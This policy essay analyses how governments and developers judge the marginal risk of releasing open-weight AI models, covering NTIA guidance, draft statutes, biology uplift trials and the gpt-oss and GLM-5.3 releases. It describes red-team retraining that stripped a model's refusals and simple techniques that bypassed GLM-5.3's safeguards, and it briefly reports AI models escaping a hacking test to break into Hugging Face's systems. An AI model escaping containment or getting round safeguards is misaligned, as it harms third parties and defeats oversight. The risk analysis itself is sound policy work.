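NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for now, monitor the risks, and remain able to intervene if the marginal risks came to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. It also argued that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering some of the evidence needed to judge whether a ban was justified.

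Officials would later choose one or more warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for intervening on each, and list possible responses. The capabilities of closed models are one important warning sign, because open models tend to catch up within months or years. NTIA calls this interval the "policymaking runway".

An appendix illustrates the idea with a grid for weapons. One axis is the training a person would need to make a weapon with AI's help, from a doctorate to none. The other is where that person could buy the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If a model helped only people with doctorates, and the materials came from a supplier with light legal controls, officials would do nothing. If it helped people with master's degrees, they would consider restricting either the model or the materials. NTIA presents the grid as an example of how to decide and does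 not propose these thresholds. The grid doesn't include a number of deaths, so officials would still need a harm threshold to decide which weapons it should cover.

If officials wait for evidence before restricting open weights, that evidence might appear only after someone has published the model, as NTIA acknowledges. Watching closed models partly solves this. But if open models trail closed ones by less than a year, officials have less than a year to notice a danger, agree on a response and put it into force. NTIA also said the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

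### One release and three baselines

NTIA's conditions correspond to three possible baselines: a world without AI, a world with only closed models, and the current world, where people already have older open models on their computers. The invented figures below, for yearly losses from ransomware, show how much the choice of baseline matters. They assume a policy that treats $500 million of added losses a year as significant.

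| Baseline | Yearly losses in the baseline | Yearly losses after the release | Added by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Existing closed models only | $1.6 billion | $2 billion | $400 million |
| Existing closed and open models | $1.98 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |

The same release is significant compared with a world without AI, where the difference is twice the threshold, but negligible compared with the models that people can already download, where it is a twenty-fifth of the threshold. An evaluator who restricted a release only if the difference was significant on all three comparisons, in the spirit of NTIA's conditions, would permit this one because the smallest difference is below the threshold.

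Each baseline suits a different question. The comparison with no AI measures the total harm from AI, which matters to a government planning its defences. But it is an unfair test of a single release, because it includes $980 million of losses that other models had already made possible.

The comparison with closed models helps a developer choose between publishing a model and hosting it. The result depends on how well hosted models' safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, because users have bypassed these safeguards. This is a fair point, but it has the odd consequence that publishing weights would look less harmful if every company let its safeguards weaken.

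For a single decision to publish, the best baseline is the world as it is, including older open models, because withholding the new model would not remove them. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release included a comparison with older open models. But with this baseline, one careless release makes every later release of a similar model look harmless. NTIA cautions that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

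This baseline also fails when two developers publish equivalent models at the same time. Suppose either model alone would raise yearly losses from $2 billion to $2.6 billion, and releasing both would raise them no further. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added nothing, given the other's. Yet together the two releases add $600 million a year in losses, and under this baseline neither developer is responsible for any of it.

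### Causal tests in the statutes

Legislators don't usually name a baseline, but their wording on causation also affects which harm counts. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the deaths or losses. On an ordinary reading, a model can contribute materially to an attack that would have happened without it. For example, if a gang writes its malware with a new model when an older one would have worked equally well, the new model contributed a great deal to the attack without adding to the harm.

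SB 53 narrows this with an exemption. As Gluck summarises it, the definition does not cover risks from information that a model provides if the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from another source. This is a test of marginal risk, but only for information. It would exempt a model that repeats a chemistry textbook, but probably not one that spends three weeks correcting a user's mistakes. Even if every fact the second model relies on is in a library, the library doesn't offer similar coaching.

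This kind of exemption works only if other AI models don't count as sources. Otherwise, the first model to reveal something dangerous would exempt every later model that repeated it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter about causation, and therefore easier on developers. It covered harm that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". If a person used the model to do the harm, three further conditions applied:

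- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The "probable consequence" condition would have mattered a great deal for open-weight models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will use a published model in an attack that kills 200 people, which makes the expected death toll 20. If "probable" means more likely than not, the attack is not a probable consequence of publishing the model, and the deaths would not count as critical harm even if the attack took place.

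Whether the condition is met also depends on how broadly a court describes the person's conduct. If millions of people download a model, some of them will almost certainly commit crimes with it, but any particular massacre remains unlikely. A prosecutor would describe the conduct broadly, as "criminal misuse", while the developer's lawyers would describe it narrowly, as an attack by a specific group on a specific town.

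New York dropped the condition when it adopted California's definition. This made the definition more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a 10% chance of mass killing can be a foreseeable and material risk without being a probable consequence. The June wording is better suited to deciding afterwards whether a developer should pay for harm that someone else caused.

### Trials of AI help for novices

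Because there have been few biological attacks to learn from, researchers have run trials in which novices attempt the same biological tasks, some using AI and others using only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model parts of producing a virus. Only about one in 17 completed the core tasks, and access to AI made no significant difference. The results surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions about the trial.

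The finding is weaker than it sounds because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by about 40%, with a plausible range from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 160%. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

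AI helped much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. One likely reason AI helped less in the laboratory is that work there requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

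Neither result is an estimate of real-world harm. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and the materials, and split the process into separate tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. On the other hand, their participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and they used models from mid-2025. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites later work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through a hazardous laboratory procedure. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. An estimate of expected harm also requires knowing how many people would attempt an attack, which trials of this kind don't measure.

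The comparison group in these trials had only the internet, so the baseline is no AI. A developer deciding whether to publish weights also needs a group that uses the best open model already available. Adding this group would be affordable. One of the laboratory trial's researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says most of it is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward.

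Timing is the greater difficulty. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The article for METR proposes separate trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. If a trial revealed a danger, the company would tighten its safeguards. The article says this works only for releases that a company can meaningfully reverse. A developer of open weights would have to finish the trial before publishing, perhaps while offering the model through an API.

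### Small increases that add up

The main objection to judging each release by its marginal risk is that the total risk can grow substantially even if the increase from each release appears acceptable (Bengio et al., *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

Suppose misuse of AI costs $1 billion a year, and each new open-weight model raises those losses by 5%. Suppose also that a policy blocks any release that would add $500 million or more to yearly losses, and that it compares each model with those already available.

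| Release | Yearly losses afterwards | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1.05 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| 8th | $1.48 billion | $70 million | $477 million |
| 9th | $1.55 billion | $74 million | $551 million |
| 20th | $2.65 billion | $126 million | $1.65 billion |

All twenty releases pass because none adds more than about a quarter of the permitted harm, but together they add more than three times the permitted amount.

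Testing might also fail to reveal a series of small increases. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at some dangerous task with the existing models, and a new model raises this to 10.5%, a relative increase of 5%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need nearly 58,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 per group. An evaluator would correctly report that each new model showed no statistically significant increase over the last.

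However, the total need not grow, because defences also improve. This is why Kapoor and colleagues ask how easily people can respond to a new risk. If better security cut losses by 5% between each release and the next, yearly losses after twenty releases would be slightly lower than at the start. The objection is therefore strongest where defences improve slowly, as they may in biology, or barely exist, as with fake intimate images.

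One remedy is a cumulative budget, which limits the harm that all releases together may add. The ninth release would push the total past a budget of $500 million. The budget would have to cover the whole industry. If five companies each published four of the twenty models, the average company would add about $330 million, and most or all of them could claim to be within a $500 million budget of their own. But someone would have to divide up an industry-wide budget. If it went to whoever published first, companies would hurry to release their models before it ran out.

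A fixed baseline is simpler. Evaluators would compare every model with the tools available on a set date, such as 1 January 2025, however many models had come out since. This also solves the problem of the two developers who publish at the same time, because neither can use the other's model as an excuse. But the comparison becomes more speculative each year. By 2030, nobody will know what cybercrime would have looked like if AI had stopped improving in 2025.

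Tse and colleagues prefer periodic review, in which developers check whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, its tools or the form of its release. Reviews are easier to implement than a budget, but a developer that reviews its own threshold can always conclude that the threshold needs no change.

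Another of their proposals could make the accumulation worse. Open models that exceed the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, those that equal them would get standard tests, and those well below them would get lighter checks. This saves effort, but the best closed models keep improving. A model that would have needed the strictest tests in 2025 might qualify for lighter checks in 2027, although it would be just as capable of helping a criminal. Adding a fixed capability threshold, above which no model qualifies for lighter checks, would avoid this.

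### If an equivalent model is already available

A serious objection to budgets and fixed baselines is that, in the example, the developer of the ninth model would have to withhold it because of harm that came mostly from the first eight. Withholding it would prevent $74 million of losses a year but not the other $477 million, and users would lose the model's benefits. If a tenth developer in another country then published an equivalent model, the $74 million in annual losses would return. NTIA similarly argued that if other countries that can build such models don't restrict them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does.

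This argument is much stronger for the ninth open model with a dangerous ability than for the first. When no open model has the ability, withholding the first one that does can prevent all the harm its release would cause, at least for a while. NTIA notes that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model, because the capability may be impossible to remove afterwards.

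Even a temporary delay has some value. If a release would add $600 million of losses a year and an equivalent model will appear in four months, withholding it prevents about $200 million of losses. If the equivalent is two years away, withholding prevents $1.2 billion and gives defenders two years to prepare. The developer therefore needs to forecast when others will catch up, and it has a commercial incentive to predict that this will happen soon.

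A rule could limit this temptation by requiring the developer to name a model that anyone can already download, and to show by testing that it gives attackers about as much help as the new one. A model that a rival has only announced would not count. The developer would need to test both models in the form that a capable attacker would use, with safeguards removed and further training for the harmful task.

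When an equivalent model really is available, exceeding a cumulative budget should lead to measures other than withholding the new one. NTIA suggests considering whether measures further along the path to harm, such as controls on physical materials and better filters for fraudulent emails, would work better than restricting weights. Such measures also reduce harm from models already on people's computers, which withholding the ninth model would not do.

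## How the definitions worked in actual release decisions

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, after its researchers had tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. A year later the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 but withheld its weights for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability before publishing them.

| Question | gpt-oss | GLM-5.3 |
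|---|---|---|
| Which harm did the developer consider? | Biological weapons and hacking | Hacking |
| How large a harm counted? | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, under the company's general policy | No figure in the model card |
| What evidence stood in for harm? | Test scores after hostile retraining, compared with other models' scores | Scores for finding and exploiting software flaws |
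| Who decided? | OpenAI, with comments from outsiders | Z.ai, after tests by security partners it had selected |

### gpt-oss: from severe harm to test scores

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, which is little help if users can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead took the role of an attacker on OpenAI's behalf. They assumed an attacking team with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, which could retrain gpt-oss but could not build an equivalent model from scratch.

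OpenAI's researchers began by rewarding gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests, which cut refusals almost to zero without making the model less capable. To make it better at biology, they trained it to search the web as it worked and gave it laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver typically breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They did not test AI self-improvement, the other category in OpenAI's policy, because they thought gpt-oss was nowhere near a dangerous level.

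The retrained gpt-oss model answered written questions about biology well, but it was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI's closed model o3 beat it on all but one of the company's own biology tests, where gpt-oss led by one point. It usually matched or slightly beat three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Retraining barely improved its hacking. In simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints.

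OpenAI's definition of severe harm is about deaths and dollars, and these are scores on tests. For biology, the company got from one to the other in four steps:

1. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm.
2. In biology, this means giving novices enough help to create a known biological threat.
3. Since researchers can hardly let novices try, they used substitutes, mostly harmless tasks such as correcting a protocol.
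4. They compared the scores with those of o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

The number of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm is not used after the first step. If OpenAI had set it at 50, every score would have been the same, and the verdict would have changed only if the company had also lowered the level it calls High.

The definition had more influence on what the researchers tested. They tested whether the model could help with biological weapons and automated attacks on networks, but not with fraud, although they mention reports that criminals were already using language models for phishing. Anterola and colleagues estimate that phishing and business email fraud would make up about half of the yearly harm added by public access to a much stronger model. A definition that counted yearly totals would have required OpenAI to test for help with fraud.

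The tests could have overstated or understated the risk of releasing gpt-oss. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But their hacking puzzles included no real undiscovered flaws, and they gave the model only basic tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of it. They also estimate that 367 attempts per puzzle would raise the model's success rate on professional-level puzzles to 75%. Someone searching open-source code in private can fail that often without being noticed, but someone attacking a live network probably cannot.

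Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small, but warned that their results were noisy. Because OpenAI could not intervene after publication, they gave the comparison with existing models more weight than in earlier releases. They did not propose a lower capability limit for open weights, and they left the final decision to OpenAI's wider process. The evaluation organisation METR and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio commented on the work, and SecureBio helped run some of the tests, but OpenAI wrote the definition and made the decision. On this evidence, publication was probably the right choice, mainly because people could already download models about as capable.

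### GLM-5.3: a delay without a stated threshold

GLM-5.3 was a harder case because it was clearly better at hacking than earlier open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, and that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. In a post quoted on traeai, the company said the model's abilities could help defenders but "also create clear dual-use risks".

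eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights before this delay. Wagner isn't a neutral observer, since Concordia AI later co-wrote its open-weight framework with Z.ai.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the model with its predecessor, with the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, and with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol, among others. One of the three tests, CyberGym, measures whether a model can find known flaws in software. The other two measure whether it can turn flaws into working attacks.

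| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 293 |

The model card says that hacking ability developed faster than Z.ai expected. It doesn't include results from the safety tests or state how much harm would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

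ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% does not mean that it completed more than half of the attacks. Kimi K3, for example, scored 32.2% in Z.ai's table. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks and it never achieved the most severe outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 such successes.

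Outside assessments of GLM-5.3 appeared after Z.ai had published the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

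Governments can test an open-weight model before its weights are published. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the open-weight release as a future event, so the testers seem to have evaluated the model in the days between the hosted launch and that release.

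Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights gave defenders a head start. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai, two universities and several Chinese security firms used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and the maintainers could begin repairs before attackers had the weights. The delay itself prevented little misuse. If a release would add $600 million of losses a year, delaying it by two weeks would prevent about $23 million of those losses.

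The delay also had a planned length from the start. A safety test can block a release only if a bad enough result would extend the delay, and neither the model card nor Axios' report mentions a result that would have done so. OpenAI and Anthropic placed a more lasting restriction on their strongest hacking models by requiring organisations to register before using them. Z.ai could not require registration and also publish the weights.

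gpt-oss roughly matched the open models of its day, which favoured releasing it. GLM-5.3 was 22 percentage points ahead of Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so the same reasoning counts against its release. Z.ai therefore made the riskier of the two releases, and it also published less of its reasoning. Outsiders can't tell whether the release was wrong, because Z.ai may have had good results that it didn't publish.

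### The framework that followed

Three months after announcing GLM-5.3, Z.ai published general rules for such decisions with Concordia AI. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a release on four factors:

- *Deployment environment*: where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
- *Threat source*: who or what could cause harm, including accidents as well as attackers.
- *Enabling capability*: what a skilled team could get the model to do after modifying it.
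- *Societal resilience*: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three factors exceeds what society can absorb.

Publishing a model's weights worsens the first two factors even if the model stays the same. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tricks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. The weaker groups benefit from the stronger ones' work, because once a professional team has removed the safeguards and posted its version online, an ordinary user only has to download it. This is partly why the framework sets a lower capability limit for open weights than for hosted models.

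A developer could count the same danger twice. One reason to set a lower limit is that attackers can retrain the released model to make it more dangerous. If the developer has already retrained the model this way before measuring it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the score includes that danger. The limit should then be lower only to account for the larger number of users and the lack of monitoring.

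Whether a model's harm exceeds a fixed threshold depends on resilience, which varies by place and time. Suppose criminals use a published model for 1,000 attacks a year on hospitals in each of two countries, and each successful attack costs $1 million. In the first country, hospitals install security updates within days and 5% of attacks succeed, costing $50 million a year. In the second, updates take months and 20% succeed, costing $200 million. Under a limit of $100 million a year per country, the release would be acceptable only in the first. If the second country modernised its hospitals and cut the success rate to 8%, its yearly loss would fall to $80 million and the same model would become acceptable there.

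Because people in both countries can download the model, the limit on what can be released effectively depends on the less resilient country. But governments can make future releases safer by improving resilience, for instance by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. After a model is published, resilience can also fall, or attackers can find new ways to use the model. The framework allows a developer to move a published model into the red zone, but by then only others, such as hosting sites and defenders, can reduce the risk.

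Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the four factors holistically and give no specific number of deaths or losses to use. Each developer would have to choose its own figure, like the $100 million in the example, so two companies could agree about everything a model can do and still put it in different zones.

The framework presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access but doesn't assign the model to a zone. Full publication belongs in the green zone, where the risk must be broadly acceptable even for versions without safeguards. Z.ai's decision fits that rule only if the company considered the risk from an unrestricted GLM-5.3 acceptable. Fasano and colleagues evidently disagree, and the framework includes no figure that could settle who is right.

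Under the framework, open models need the most intensive testing when they outperform the best closed ones. This rule is just as hard to apply, because the framework doesn't specify which test to use for the comparison. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the best closed models on CyberGym but trailed far behind them on ExploitBench. ExploitBench is probably the better guide, since an attacker needs to exploit flaws as well as find them.

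### The dispute of July 2026

A few weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, American companies argued publicly about how governments should treat open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces the argument to Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. PPC Land describes reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

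On 24 July, 77 companies and other organisations defended open weights in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The letter acknowledges "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of weights once they are published, but opposes banning open weights. It says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

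Anthropic, which did not sign, replied three days later that it had never advocated a ban. It called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. It asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. It also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs).

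Neither document defines how large a harm must be to count as significant, and the two sides do not disagree on this point. Both sides accept that publication carries some risk and reject a ban on the whole category.

The letter and Anthropic differ on whether open weights help defenders or attackers more. The letter says open models "broaden defensive capability" and let many teams find and repair flaws. Anthropic thinks it at least as likely that attackers will gain more than defenders, particularly in biology. This is also a disagreement about how likely harm is, because an attack's chance of success depends on how well defenders keep up.

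The other disagreement is about when to act. The letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warns against premature restrictions, whereas Anthropic wants evidence before release. Waiting for harm to be demonstrated is tolerable for fraud that grows slowly but makes no sense for a pandemic, unless a laboratory test counts as a demonstration. That may be what the letter means, since it also endorses rigorous evaluation and adversarial testing.

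Anthropic's proposal is also incomplete because it specifies which models should be tested but not which results should prevent their release. Without a threshold, a developer could get worrying scores and still be completely free to decide what they mean, as Z.ai was in August. The testing would also have to be global to work, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the Chinese government would have to agree to it.

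Both sides of the argument have commercial interests. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Many signatories of the letter profit from open models, for example by selling the chips and cloud services that run them. Signing the letter did not commit a company to welcoming every release. OpenAI signed, and on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His post linked to the launch of GLM-5.3.

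### Do open weights help defenders?

An incident from the same month supports the letter. OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack. It used the Chinese model because safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help, according to Axios. A defender and an attacker often ask a model for the same thing, and the company hosting the model can't always tell which one is asking.

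Developers can also equip defenders without publishing a model's weights, as Anthropic did when it gave its Mythos model to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues say these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. That is about four times the number Z.ai reported, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the two groups searched different software and may have counted differently.

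The weakness of selected access is that someone has to choose who gets the model, and a small hospital is unlikely to be on Anthropic's list. The hospital is also unlikely to own the computers needed to run GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, though it could pay a local company to run it. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect an organisation until it installs the fix, and small organisations are often the last to do so.

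How quickly attackers would catch up without a given release also matters. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Selected access gives defenders an advantage only while that gap lasts, so a shorter gap leaves them less time to use it.

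The evidence for openness is mixed for hacking, and whether openness helps may depend on how quickly people patch their software. The case is much weaker in biology, because people can't be protected from a pathogen as quickly as software can be patched, and a company can give vaccine researchers access to a model without giving it to everyone else.

### Weighing benefits against harm

A release decision that counts only added harm should also count only added benefits. Both should usually be measured against restricted access to the same model, since few developers would delete a model they decided not to release.

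| Benefit | What hosted or vetted access can provide | What only a download provides |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Many experiments, including on the weights themselves if the developer allows it | Study without the developer's permission, and results that others can still check after the developer retires the model |
| Privacy | A contract that limits what the host does with the data | Data that never leaves the user's own computers |
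| Competition | Lower prices, if several companies host similar models | Rivals that can adapt the model and sell it themselves |
| Defence | Help for defenders whom the developer has approved | Help for any defender with enough computing power, including those whose requests a host would refuse |

Vetted access preserves much of the research benefit of releasing a model but loses most of the benefits for privacy and competition. Those benefits don't necessarily require the newest model, though. For example, a clinic that wants to summarise its records in-house may do well with last year's model.

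The benefits of a release also depend on which alternatives are already available. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites an index of economically useful tasks on which GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, though GLM-5.3 cost about a fifth less per task. For ordinary work, people who could already download Kimi K3 therefore saved a modest amount. The gain in the ability to exploit software was much larger, and it was useful to both attackers and defenders. The index doesn't measure everything a model is good for, and GLM-5.3 may be considerably better at long programming jobs, but these figures suggest that the case for publishing it depended mainly on its value to defenders.

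One argument for letting a sufficiently grave harm override all benefits is that simply adding up harms and benefits can justify many deaths in return for small gains. If 500 million people each gained $10 from a model, the total benefit would be $5 billion, which would justify about 365 expected deaths at the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per life. Few people would knowingly publish a model that enabled the murder of 365 people so that everyone else could gain $10. Societies accept deaths from cars in return for convenience, but most people at risk from cars also use them, and governments can change the speed limit later. The victims of a released model may never have used it, and nobody can withdraw the weights.

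A ban on any chance of grave harm would rule out almost every capable model. A workable rule would set a maximum probability for the gravest harms, such as a pandemic, and weigh a model's benefits only if its risk stays below that limit.

Even this rule needs an exception when the benefit is of the same kind as the harm. Suppose that publishing a biology model would raise the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, but would help researchers reduce the chance of an equally deadly natural pandemic by 0.3 points. Withholding the model would then make a pandemic more likely. But if approved researchers could achieve the same reduction with a hosted version, publishing the model would only add risk. The letter's claim about defence therefore deserves more weight than its claims about prices and competition, because better defence can prevent the same harms that openness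 might cause.

To apply such a rule, a developer would have to estimate and publish the probability of the most serious harm. Wallace and colleagues gave no such estimate for gpt-oss, and Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 doesn't include one.
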